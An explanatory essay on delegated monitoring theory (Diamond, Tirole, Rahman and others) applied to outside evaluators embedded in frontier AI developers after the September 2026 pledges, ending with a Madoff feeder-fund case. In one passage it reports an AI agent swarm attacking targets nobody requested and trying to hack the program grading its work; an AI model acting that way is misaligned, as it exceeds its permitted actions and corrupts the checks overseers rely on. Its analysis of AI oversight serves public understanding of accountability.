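# Independent monitors of AI developers, and who monitors the monitor

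## What a delegated monitor is, and why AI developers now have them

A delegated monitor watches someone on behalf of many others who cannot each afford to do so. Auditors examine company accounts for shareholders, banks monitor borrowers for depositors, and in many investment funds a bank called the depositary oversees the fund's operator for investors. The people the monitor works for are its principals, and the firm it watches is the monitored party. In September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, supported letting monitors of this kind work inside their companies, with the public as the principal.

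Delegated monitoring exists because a check costs the same however little the person paying for it has at stake. Suppose 10,000 people each put £5,000 into a fund, and a proper check on the fund's manager costs £20,000. No investor will spend £20,000 to protect £5,000. If they all did, the checks would cost £200 million, four times what the fund holds. If they share one checker, each investor pays £2. Even an investor who could afford a private check has a reason to wait, because someone else might pay for one and its findings would protect everyone.

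Investors who share a monitor cannot see whether it did the work. A careful check of an honest manager produces a report with no findings, and a monitor that checked nothing can produce the same report. Years may pass before a loss reveals that the checking was not done, and a lucky fund may never suffer one. The monitor can therefore skip the work to save effort, or to stay on good terms with a firm that it deals with every week and that may pay its fee. When a monitor comes to serve the interests of the party it watches, this is usually called capture. The delegation cost is the cost of giving the monitor a reason to do its job honestly, on top of the cost of the checking itself.

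Appointing a second monitor to watch the first does not solve the problem, because the investors cannot see what the second one does either, and a third would need a fourth. In practice, something has to end this regress. One possibility is a monitor with so much of its own at stake that nobody needs to inspect it, which is how the economist Douglas Diamond explained in 1984 why depositors can leave lending to banks. Another is a public body that answers to elected politicians, though those politicians answer to voters, who include the people who could not do the checking in the first place.

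### Who watches whom in an investment fund

An investment fund pools the money of many investors and buys shares, bonds or property with it. The manager decides what to buy and sell. The operator is the firm legally responsible for running the fund. It values the holdings, sets the price at which investors join and leave, and must make sure the fund follows its own rules. In a British fund company the operator is called the authorised corporate director, or ACD. The manager and the ACD sometimes belong to the same group, but in other cases the ACD hires an outside manager and has to monitor it.

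The depositary holds the fund's assets so that a dishonest manager cannot easily take them. European and British law also requires it to oversee the operator. It must make sure that the operator prices the fund properly and respects the investment limits, and it must refuse instructions that break the law or the fund's rules. A firm that only holds the assets is called a custodian. In funds set up as trusts, a trustee oversees the operator. New Zealand law now calls a similar outside firm a "supervisor", and American mutual funds leave most of the oversight to a board of directors.

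An auditor gives an opinion on the fund's accounts once a year but does not judge whether the investments were wise. The state regulator oversees all these firms. It licenses operators and depositaries, writes the rules, and can fine a firm or close it down. Auditors also have their own monitors. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects the firms that audit listed companies.

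So an investor has, on paper, an operator monitoring the manager, a depositary monitoring the operator, an auditor checking the accounts and a regulator overseeing them all. This protects the investor less than four independent monitors would. The operator normally has a large say in choosing the depositary and the auditor, the fund usually pays them, and much of their work starts from records that the operator or its contractors supply. If those records are false, several monitors can fail together.

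### The same roles around a frontier developer

A frontier developer is both manager and operator, since it decides what to train and also answers for whether the result is safe. Its own safety staff do the first round of checking. The closest outside equivalent to a depositary is an embedded evaluator, an organisation whose people work inside the developer with access to internal systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has let in a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. In November, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced agreements with four outside assessors.

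The comparison with a depositary is imperfect because a depositary holds the fund's assets and can refuse to release them, while an embedded evaluator holds only information. The model stays on the company's computers whatever the evaluator concludes.

The public lacks information about AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reported that at the start of 2026 most outside assessments relied on public information and public products, so readers could not learn the exact conditions of a test or whether a company had softened or withheld a bad result. Developers that gave outsiders more access did so under private contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The public also knows little about models that a company uses only internally, which can do harm without being sold.

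Some of this secrecy has good reasons. Anthropic has explained that some details could help malicious actors and that others, such as information about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. But the company whose conduct is in question also decides what is too sensitive to publish. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that even in Anthropic's own risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singled out that line as the most telling in Amodei's essay, because a long report can still be incomplete.

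A monitor narrows this gap but doesn't close it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published without most of its best evidence, because Anthropic had used its right to redact. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that material had been redacted, and say whether its findings relied on that material. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up its competitors. Readers therefore know more than they would from the company alone, but they still have to trust METR's reading of the evidence.

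### The pledges of September 2026

Developers were already discussing outside checks. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government oversight. By mid-September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

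In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress for two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and might outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, and he thought it a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure.

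His plan had three steps. First, every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models were aligned, meaning that they pursued the goals their makers intended. Their work would cover the training process as well as the finished model. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

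A company could take only the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to it at once. Amodei cited banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. He also called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. That makes rival developers principals of the monitor, along with the public, because a developer that slows down loses ground if its rivals only pretend to, and it cannot inspect them itself.

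Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace in reply within nine hours. Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella each posted in support of embedding outside organisations. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, noted how unusual this agreement was, given that Musk co-founded OpenAI and now attacks Altman, and that former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic because they thought Altman was commercialising the technology too fast. Agreement among people who dislike one another is some evidence that they are worried, but weak evidence of what they will do. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) was already emphasising that putting the idea into practice would be much harder.

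Evaluators and academics then tried to define the offer more precisely. On 18 September more than 100 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It set five conditions: independence, a variety of evaluators, openness about methods and findings, protection from retaliation, and the same access as a company's own highly privileged staff. Several other signatories run or work for organisations that do such evaluations, including METR, so the letter is partly a list of the terms on which they want to work.

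The White House followed on 29 September with the Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump signed with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the accord's four layers. The first is a set of internal controls that track what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The second is an internal team that checks that those controls work. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems found.

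None of this is law. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Deutscher (2026) quoted that sentence in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* and pointed out that the companies already followed several of the recommended practices.

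The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published a set. By 31 December 2026, each of the six companies is to hire an external auditor, form its internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee by then. The pledges remain voluntary. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, because there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

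Anthropic had already opened its systems to METR's team in October. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that legislation cover embedded evaluators, auditing, risk assessments, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development.

### Five questions to ask of a monitor

How much anyone should rely on such a monitor depends on who appoints and pays it, what it can see, what it can do, what it loses if it is wrong, and who checks it.

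The Accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, as most corporate audits do. An auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be agreeable. The AI Evaluator Forum letter would rule out evaluators that a developer owns, governs or does other significant business with, and any payment that depends on the findings. Brundage and colleagues would add standard terms that stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on those companies.

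Two reports that are both called "independent" may be based on very different amounts of access. The same authors propose four levels of assurance. At level one the auditor depends largely on what the company provides, while at level four it could rule out any serious deception by the company. In January they placed the best existing practice at level one and judged levels three and four not yet feasible. Employee-like access is a step towards level two, which requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

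A monitor with full access may still have little power to act on what it finds. Amodei described embedded evaluators as verifying, reporting and helping to assess, and his list includes no power to halt a training run or a release. Under the Accord, the company's own board committee is responsible for seeing that problems get fixed. The evaluator's main means of influence is therefore publicity, so the redaction right, the developer's contractual power to remove information from a monitor's public report, matters a great deal. The open letter would allow redaction only for a limited period and only to protect a short list of interests, such as security, privacy and critical intellectual property. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public.

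European law generally obliges a depositary to replace assets lost in its custody, which gives it a strong reason to look after them. A nonprofit evaluator that misses a danger has no comparable sum at risk, so its main reason to be careful is its reputation. It can also lose access or funding, or be sued, over an accurate but unflattering report. The letter's condition on retaliation addresses that risk, but not the risk that a monitor is careless.

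The last question is who monitors the monitor. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, a nonprofit body with government-approved standards and the authority to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, took up the same question after the Accord, in an article with the standfirst "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her firm sells accredited AI assurance services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

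## The theory: when a monitor can be trusted without being watched

Most depositors never ask how carefully their bank checks its borrowers. Diamond (1984), in *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring*, argued that they do not need to, even without regulatory inspections or deposit insurance. His result holds only under certain conditions, and other economists have since worked out what goes wrong when one is missing and what might replace it.

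### A loan that nobody checks

Diamond (1996), in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, reworked the model with numbers simple enough to follow by hand. A borrower needs $1 million for a project and has no money of his own. Each lender has $100, so he needs 10,000 of them. The project returns $1.4 million with probability 0.8 and $1 million with probability 0.2, an average of $1.32 million. The lenders want an average return of 5%, or $1.05 million in total, so the project is worth funding. Everyone knows these odds, but only the borrower sees how the project turns out, and he can keep whatever he does not hand over.

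A share of the profits is worth nothing to the lenders, because the borrower will report that there were none. They need a threat, so they use a debt contract, in which they fix a sum and close the business if he pays less. Diamond assumes that closure destroys the project and leaves nothing for either side. The borrower could always pay $1 million, but the lenders require $1.05 million on average. He cannot pay more than $1 million in a bad year, so if they demand more, they will close the business with probability 0.2 and collect with probability 0.8. To average $1.05 million they must demand $1.05 million ÷ 0.8, or $1,312,500. The borrower therefore pays 31.25% interest, and the 0.2 probability of destroying $1 million wastes $200,000 on average.

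A lender who could see the accounts would avoid that waste. In a bad year he would accept the $1 million and leave the business open, and in a good year he would insist on full payment. Diamond puts the cost of such a check at $200, which is a bargain if one person does it. If all 10,000 lenders check, they spend $2 million, more than the project ever returns. The alternative is to appoint someone to check for all of them, which is worthwhile when

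K + D ≤ min[S, m × K]

K is the cost of one check ($200), S is the saving from checking ($200,000), m is the number of lenders per borrower (10,000), and D is the delegation cost per borrower. The right-hand side is the cost of not delegating, which means either putting up with the waste or having every lender check, whichever is cheaper. Here it is cheaper to put up with the waste, which costs $200,000. If the monitor were honest by nature, D would be zero and delegation would cost only $200, so whether delegation is worthwhile depends almost entirely on D.

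### A bank with one loan and a bank with two

Suppose the 10,000 people deposit their money with a banker, who lends it to the borrower and checks on him. They cannot see whether she checked or what she found, and she could pocket the money as easily as he could. So they threaten her in the same way. If she pays less than the agreed sum, they will close the bank, which again leaves nothing for anyone.

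A bank with one loan gains nothing from this. It has to promise its depositors more than $1 million, because they need to receive $1.05 million on average. In a bad year the banker checks, sees that the borrower has only $1 million, and collects it without closing the borrower's business. That is too little to pay the depositors, so they close the bank. This happens with probability 0.2, as often as the lenders would have closed the borrower's business, and the check adds $200 to the total cost.

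If the banker now lends $2 million from 20,000 depositors to two borrowers whose projects succeed or fail independently, both do well with probability 0.64, exactly one does well with probability 0.32, and neither does with probability 0.04. If the good loan can cover the shortfall on the bad one, the bank fails only when both go bad. Depositors then collect with probability 0.96, so they must be promised $2,187,500, or 9.375% interest, to receive $2.1 million on average. When one loan goes bad, the banker collects $1 million on it, so full repayment on the other must be at least $1,187,500.

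If each borrower promised exactly $1,187,500, she would not bother to check. Checking changes her income only when exactly one loan goes bad, because two good loans pay in full without it and two bad loans sink the bank anyway. At $1,187,500, everything she collects when one loan goes bad goes to the depositors. The two checks cost her $400 of effort, and the probability that exactly one loan goes bad is 0.32, so she needs at least $1,250 left over in that case (0.32 × $1,250 = $400). Each borrower must therefore promise $1,188,750. The bank lends at 18.875%, far below the 31.25% that the borrower would pay without a monitor.

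This leaves the banker with $190,000 when both loans do well and $1,250 when only one does, an average of $122,000 for $400 of work. Economists call the excess a control rent, the profit a monitor must earn so that she has something to lose by neglecting her task. Competitors cannot eliminate this rent by offering cheaper loans, because a two-loan banker who charged less would stop checking.

The rent comes to $60,800 for each loan. The delegation cost also includes the value that depositors destroy when they close the bank. That is 0.04 × $2 million, or $80,000 on two loans and $40,000 on each, so D is $100,800 per borrower. Diamond's article puts it at $140,800 (0.08 + 0.0608, in millions of dollars), because he counted the loss on both loans against a single borrower. The lower figure agrees with an account of where the project's average return of $1.32 million goes:

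| Average amount per loan | Unmonitored debt | Two-loan bank |
|---|---|---|
| To the lenders or depositors | $1,050,000 | $1,050,000 |
| To the borrower | $70,000 | $169,000 |
| To the banker | none | $61,000 |
| Destroyed by closures | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $1,320,000 | $1,320,000 |

The banker's $61,000 includes $200 to cover her check. The borrower is $99,000 better off with the bank, which is the $200,000 saving minus K and the corrected D. Diamond's conclusion holds despite the slip, since K + D is well under $200,000 with either figure for D. The rent moves money from the borrower to the banker, so only the $40,000 is lost.

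As the bank makes more independent loans, its chance of failure and the control rent both shrink towards zero. In the limit, the bank can lend at 6.275%, and the borrower's average cost of funds is 5.02%, the depositors' 5% plus the cost of the check. Diamond called this result too strong, because in practice borrowers tend to default together and no bank has unlimited loans.

### What the result needs

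The depositors don't need to watch this banker because she loses when she fails, they can see whether she has failed, and she has enough independent borrowers that an honest banker rarely fails.

In the 1996 version, the banker has no wealth for the depositors to take. She can lose only her future profit, so she needs the control rent. In 1984 Diamond had instead assumed nonmonetary penalties, which allowed the monitor to work without a rent. Principals therefore have to find a monitor who already has something to lose, or pay her enough that she does. An insurer that must pay for the accidents of the firms it inspects already has something to lose. The threat of loss can also stop working because, as Diamond pointed out, a banker who expects her bank to fail soon has no reason left to check anything.

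The depositors can easily see whether the banker paid them on the day she promised, even though they do not see the loans, her checks or her findings. A fund investor has no such signal from a depositary or trustee, which promises oversight but not a return. If the fund falls in value, the investor cannot easily tell bad luck from neglect. Debt avoids this problem because the reason for a missed payment does not matter. This is harsh, since depositors will sometimes close the bank of a banker who checked both loans but was unlucky.

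Because the two loans are independent, a banker who checks both fails with probability 0.04. One who never checks fails whenever either loan goes bad, which has probability 0.36, nine times as high. If the two projects always succeeded or failed together, the diligent banker would fail with probability 0.2, the same as a bank with one loan. Much less correlation is enough to remove the bank's advantage. If both loans went bad together 9% of the time instead of 4%, with each still failing one time in five, the bank would have to charge about 31%, and the borrower might as well do without it.

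Diamond applied this to the old American ban on interstate banking, which kept banks small and tied them to local conditions. He argued that the ban raised delegation costs because banks failed more often and needed larger control rents to give their managers a reason to be careful.

### Checking the monitor only when it fails

In *Monitoring the Monitor*, Krasa and Villamil (1990) objected that Diamond's 1984 penalties had no upper limit and no precise content, and that a large enough punishment will make almost anyone behave. They replaced the penalties with a practical alternative, in which investors check the monitor themselves, but only when it pays them less than it promised.

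They made this deliberately hard for the monitor, which has no advantage over the investors in skill, information or cost. Each investor must pay separately to check it, because the findings stay private to whoever paid. With one borrower, checking the monitor costs as much as checking the borrower, so delegation achieves nothing. The cost of checking the monitor then rises in proportion to the number of borrowers, as it would if the investor had to go through every loan.

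A monitor with more borrowers also fails less often, if it promised investors less than it expects to collect. An investor's average cost of checking falls only if the failure rate drops faster than the number of borrowers grows. Suppose a check costs $200 per borrower, and a monitor with ten borrowers fails 10% of the time. Checking all ten borrowers costs $2,000, so an investor who checks only when the monitor fails spends $200 on average. If the failure rate fell only in proportion to size, a monitor with 100 borrowers would fail 1% of the time, and the average cost would still be $200. If the failure rate halves with every ten borrowers added, a monitor with 100 fails about once in 5,000 cases, and the average cost drops to about $4.

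Krasa and Villamil proved that the failure rate falls exponentially, like the halving in this example. They used the large deviation principle from probability theory, which describes how quickly an average converges to its expected value as the sample grows. So with enough borrowers, the expected cost of monitoring the monitor becomes negligible, and delegation beats direct lending.

The proof, like Diamond's, assumes that the borrowers' projects are independent, and it covers only monitors that are large enough. The published version, Krasa and Villamil (1992), emphasised that a monitor with a finite number of clients cannot diversify completely and may default. The scheme also relies on a default to trigger checking. A monitor that owes its principals only a reassuring report can never miss a payment, so they would not know when to check.

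### A supervisor who takes a bribe

Diamond's banker might neglect her work or keep the money, but she never colludes with her borrowers. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (circulated in 1985, published in 1986) studies what happens when a monitor does. In his model, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an inspector samples them, counts the faults and reports to the owner. The owner cannot tie anyone's pay to the parts' true quality, because he finds out too late or could lie about it himself. Tirole assumes that the inspector always does the count, so the only question is whether he reports it truthfully.

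If the owner could see every payment between the inspector and the worker, a flat wage would solve the problem, because an inspector who earns the same whatever he reports has no reason to lie. The owner could then use the reports to set the worker's pay. But if the payments are secret, the inspector and the worker can agree to share whatever the owner pays them and choose the report that brings in the most, however many parts are faulty. In this example, Tirole found that the owner cannot get the information at any price, so he would not hire an inspector.

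The owner is better off when he can see some other sign of quality, such as customer complaints, because he can tie the inspector's pay to it. The inspector then has a reason to be strict with the worker. This is a weaker form of Diamond's condition that the principals can see the outcome.

The owner also has a simpler defence, which is to pay the inspector for each bad report. It works if the inspector cannot invent faults and bargains with the worker only after finding one. Suppose a bad report costs the worker a £300 bonus, so he will pay up to £300 to suppress it. An inspector on a flat wage gains from any bribe, but one who earns £310 for each bad report loses £10 by accepting £300. The reward costs the owner only £10 net, because he saves the bonus.

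An inspector who can invent faults would do so to collect the £310. The owner could hire a second inspector to review the accusations, but the first could bribe him too. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) studied this problem in a chain where each monitor watches the one before. In his model, preventing collusion requires a monitor's reward to be at least as large as the punishment for the wrongdoing he could agree to hide, plus an allowance for the risk that the next monitor falsely accuses him.

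If we ignore that allowance and assume that an honest review exposes a false accusation half the time, the fine must be at least £600 to stop the first inspector inventing a fault for about £300. He would then pay the second inspector up to £600 for silence, so the second needs a reward of £600 for exposing him. That reward tempts the second inspector to make false accusations too, and deterring him takes a fine of £1,200. The amounts double with each inspector, and by the tenth the reward is over £150,000. Strulovici proved that if rewards have any upper limit and detection is imperfect, no monitor in the chain investigates honestly. Past the limit a monitor has no reason to be honest, so the one before him has nothing to fear and no reason to be honest either, and so on back to the first. Strulovici also doubted a proposal by the economist Leonid Hurwicz to bend the chain into a circle,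 so that the watched party helps to watch its own watchers, because the parties could still collude.

The proof assumes that monitors have no ethical motives and that any two neighbours in the chain can strike a secret deal that suits both. The second assumption is strong, since no court will enforce a bribe. Tirole thought such deals depend on long relationships, in which each side can return favours, and that this helps to explain why organisations use outside consultants and rotate civil servants. He also thought most of the payments would not be in money. As evidence he cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied the French state tobacco monopoly and found that its foremen mostly sided with their workers, so managers struggled to get information from them. Rotation also has a drawback, because a newcomer knows less about the people he is watching.

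The watched party can also pay the supervisor in advance to stop looking. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added this possibility to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. A reward for evidence does not directly prevent such a deal, because the supervisor never collects any evidence to sell or report. They found that the principal can ignore these deals if supervision is cheap and likely to produce information.

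The watched party can also threaten the monitor. Chassang and Padró i Miquel modelled a principal who acts on messages from an informed monitor while the agent threatens to retaliate against likely whistleblowers. If the principal acts only when the monitor complains, the agent can infer from any action that the monitor complained.

### Fees from one client, reputation with the rest

A client's ordinary fee can have the same effect on an auditor as a bribe. The first year with a new client is expensive because the auditor has to learn the business, and the profit comes in later years, so the client can threaten to take that profit away. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that the auditor's other clients reduce this pressure. An auditor whose misconduct comes to light may lose them too, so their future fees act as a bond for its good behaviour. She concluded that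 large audit firms will be more independent than small ones.

Suppose an auditor expects £1 million of future profit from each client, and one client threatens to leave unless it overlooks a false figure. Refusing costs the auditor £1 million. If it gives in, there is a 5% chance that the public finds out and half of its other clients leave. An auditor with ten clients would lose £225,000 on average by giving in, so it gives in. An auditor with 100 clients would lose about £2.5 million on average, so it refuses. With 41 clients, the two losses are equal.

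Diamond's banker needed many borrowers so that bad luck would average out, whereas DeAngelo's auditor needs many clients so that it has more to lose. It therefore does not matter whether the clients' fortunes are linked. The argument does assume that no single client is much bigger than the rest. If one client supplied a third of the auditor's profit, its threat to leave would weigh far more. The argument also treats the firm as one decision-maker, but a partner whose pay and promotion depend on one client may give in even when the firm as a whole would refuse.

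Companies choose their own auditors, and a company that wants a lenient auditor will not leave one for being lenient. An auditor's reputation therefore works as a bond only if somebody exposes its misconduct, and shareholders and lenders then distrust the accounts of any company that keeps it. Arthur Andersen had thousands of clients to lose when it approved Enron's accounts. It lost them in 2002, but the threat of losing them had not prevented the approval. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat has since tested what happens when the audited firm no longer chooses and pays its auditor.

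Concern for reputation may not even keep a monitor competent. *Monitoring with Career Concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2020) models a monitor whose ability nobody knows for sure, and which must keep investing to preserve its ability to detect manipulation. While it finds nothing, its reputation for ability falls, the watched party becomes bolder, and the monitor has less reason to invest. In the model, the monitor lets its ability decay, even though it could have prevented manipulation indefinitely.

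### Testing the monitor with planted violations

Reputation protects the principals only if the truth eventually comes out. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) proposed a method for cases where monitoring takes effort and only the monitor sees the findings. The principal secretly creates some violations herself, so she knows what an honest report of them would contain.

An earlier draft, Rahman (2010), explains this with a restaurant. Ann, the owner, pays Bob to count the till every night and tell her whether it matches the bills. If she pays a bonus for one of the two possible reports, he will make that report without counting. A flat wage removes his reason to lie, but also his reason to count. Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others she pays him only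 if he reports a match. He has to count the till to know which report will earn his wage.

Suppose counting costs Bob £10 of effort, and Ann takes money one night in ten. She offers him £100 for a correct report on those nights and £11.11 for a correct report on the others. If he always reports that the till matches, he earns £10 a night on average, and he earns the same if he always reports a mismatch. If he counts, he earns £20 on average, which leaves him with £10 after the effort. Ann needs to add only a little to make counting the better choice. She then pays about £20 for £10 of work, and the extra £10 is a control rent like the one Diamond's banker earns.

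Bob earns nothing for reporting a theft that Ann did not stage. But he cannot tell real thefts from staged ones, so with these payments he does best to report every mismatch he finds, as long as Ann caused more than one in ten of them. If a principal runs too few tests compared with the number of real violations, the monitor has a reason not to report violations.

Rahman pointed out that such testing is already common. American airport security staff see images of bombs that their employer has added to the X-ray screen. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test the patrols. New York's police department dropped wallets containing marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether they would hand them in. These tests often lead to discipline or a report to managers, which is much less exact than the pay contract in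 Rahman's model.

He also offered a way out of the regress in which every monitor needs another. If a monitor's shortcut would change what he reports in some situation, the principal can create that situation and design his pay to punish the shortcut. Otherwise, the shortcut catches misconduct just as well as the full procedure, and the principal can let him take it. The same reasoning applies to a shortcut within the shortcut, and the process ends because the monitor has a finite number of possible actions. Rahman (2009), an earlier version still, concludes that "nobody needs to monitor the monitor".

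The method has limits, several of which Rahman set out. The payments grow as the tests become rarer. If Ann took money only one night in a hundred, she would have to offer Bob £1,000 for catching it, and a principal who cannot pay that much has to test more often. Testing can also reduce output. In Rahman's main model, the principal tests a monitor by secretly telling the worker to be idle for a while, though Rahman noted that a harmless signal would do, such as asking the worker to change the colour of his socks.

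The scheme also fails if the worker tells the monitor what the principal asked him to do, because the monitor can then report correctly without looking. Rahman treated such collusion as a separate problem and said that some versions of the contract could withstand it. The principal must also be able to stage violations that look real, so she can test only for misconduct she has thought of, and a monitor who passes every test may still miss other kinds.

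The scheme also relies on the principal being honest. Ann could deny having taken the money and keep Bob's wage, so Rahman assumes a record of her instructions that both sides can verify. Strulovici added that the principal and the watched party might collude. Ann has little reason to collude, because the money in the till is hers. An official who runs tests for the public has no such stake, and an inspected firm might pay the official to warn it or to make the tests easy.

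## Madoff's feeder funds: overseers that relied on the man they oversaw

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme from his New York brokerage, paying older investors with money from newer ones. Large sums reached him through feeder funds, which collect money from investors and pass it to another manager. These funds had the monitors that investors expect. The Swiss bank UBS was the depositary of Luxalpha in Luxembourg. An HSBC company was the custodian of Primeo in the Cayman Islands, and EY, one of the world's largest accounting firms, was its auditor. Both funds still had money with Madoff, directly or through other funds, when federal agents arrested him on 11 December 2008.

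In an ordinary fund, the manager chooses a trade, a separate broker carries it out, and a custodian receives the shares. The administrator, the firm that keeps the fund's books and calculates the value of each fund share, compares the records of all three. If the manager invents a purchase, the custodian's records will not show it.

Madoff insisted on being manager, broker and custodian at once. In *Primeo Fund (in Official Liquidation) v Bank of Bermuda (Cayman) Ltd* (2023), the final judgment in the case, the Privy Council described around 20 people in one office, all under his control. They claimed to hold the securities and produced both the trade confirmations and the month-end statements, so comparing the two provided no independent check on Madoff.

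In Diamond's model, depositors learn that their banker has failed when she misses a payment. Madoff used other customers' deposits to pay anyone who asked for money back, so the one thing investors could check for themselves falsely reassured them.

### Luxalpha: one bank in several roles

The investment firm Access International Advisors set up Luxalpha with UBS in 2004. The fund was a UCITS, which can be sold to the public across the European Union once one member state approves it. Mackintosh, Hollinger and Simonian (2008), in *UBS seeks to deny duty over Madoff funds*, put its size at $1.4 billion. They reported that UBS had been its manager, custodian and administrator until that year. The bank was therefore overseeing itself, and they reported that four of the fund's six directors still worked for UBS.

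Madoff in fact did both the investing and the safekeeping. The Luxembourg regulator, the Commission de Surveillance du Secteur Financier (CSSF), disclosed in *The Madoff case* (2009), one of a series of notices with that title, that it had approved Luxalpha on the basis of documents that mentioned neither his firm nor its several roles. The sales prospectus made UBS responsible for safekeeping, but the form that investors signed stated that UBS "is not the safekeeping agent of the assets of the fund". According to The Financial Express' *Madoff case to test Luxembourg fund rules*, UBS argued that investors had asked for a fund that fed into Madoff, knew that he held the assets, and had signed a waiver.

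Irving Picard, the trustee who recovers money for Madoff's customers, tells a much more damaging story in his *Second Amended Complaint* (2022) against UBS, Access and others. Its account of what happened inside UBS and Access is allegation, which Picard hopes to prove.

Before Luxalpha, Access ran a fund called Oreades with the French bank BNP Paribas. Picard alleges that in 2003 the bank's staff worried that Madoff was both custodian and adviser, that the regulator, the CSSF, did not know about him, and that they could not confirm that he held a separate account for the fund. They asked to name him to the CSSF, and he refused. They also asked to see his trade confirmations in real time and did not get them. BNP Paribas feared that it would have to compensate investors, and Oreades closed in spring 2004. The closure did little for those investors, because at least eleven of them moved about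 $330 million into Luxalpha, a switch that Access employees called a "name change".

According to the complaint, people at UBS had the same doubts. One employee wrote that the bank normally had to refuse cases like Madoff's, because a broker should never also be the depositary. A UBS managing director who sat on Luxalpha's board replied that "business is business" and that the bank could not afford to lose 300 million. UBS then signed an agreement making Madoff's firm its sub-custodian, which holds assets on a custodian's behalf. A report sent to the CSSF in 2008 on UBS's work as custodian listed a different firm as its only American sub-custodian. Another UBS company valued Luxalpha using only Madoff's data, up to ten business days late.

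Picard also describes how UBS protected itself. In February 2004 an Access company agreed to bear any liability that UBS, or its employees on the board, incurred through Luxalpha. The agreement described UBS as a "figure head" in the fund's sponsorship and management. UBS also required Access to pay for insurance and to obtain a letter in which investors accepted the loss if Madoff's firm failed. If Picard is right, UBS did no checking and protected itself from the loss that would have given it a reason to check.

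Checking Madoff's reported trades would have taken little work. According to the complaint, in 2006 a partner at Access looked for his options trades in the records of the clearing house that handles every exchange-traded option in the United States, and found none. Access then hired a consultant, Chris Cutler, for a second opinion. In about four days' work, without contacting Madoff, Cutler found that the reported trades often exceeded the exchange's entire volume in the same options. Over lunch he advised Access's founders to leave Madoff. One of them questioned his business judgement, since the Madoff business was going well, and Access never asked him for a written report.

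### What the Luxembourg regulator found

On 2 January 2009 the CSSF reminded depositaries that they must know at all times how a fund's assets are invested and where they are, even when another firm holds them. On 25 February it ruled on UBS, describing the bank's poor due diligence as "a serious breach of the supervisory duty of a depositary bank". It gave UBS three months to put in place the necessary staff, technical means and internal rules, and to prove it had done so. Spear's reported that UBS rejected the findings and promised to "defend itself vigorously". By 27 May the CSSF was satisfied with the bank's changes.

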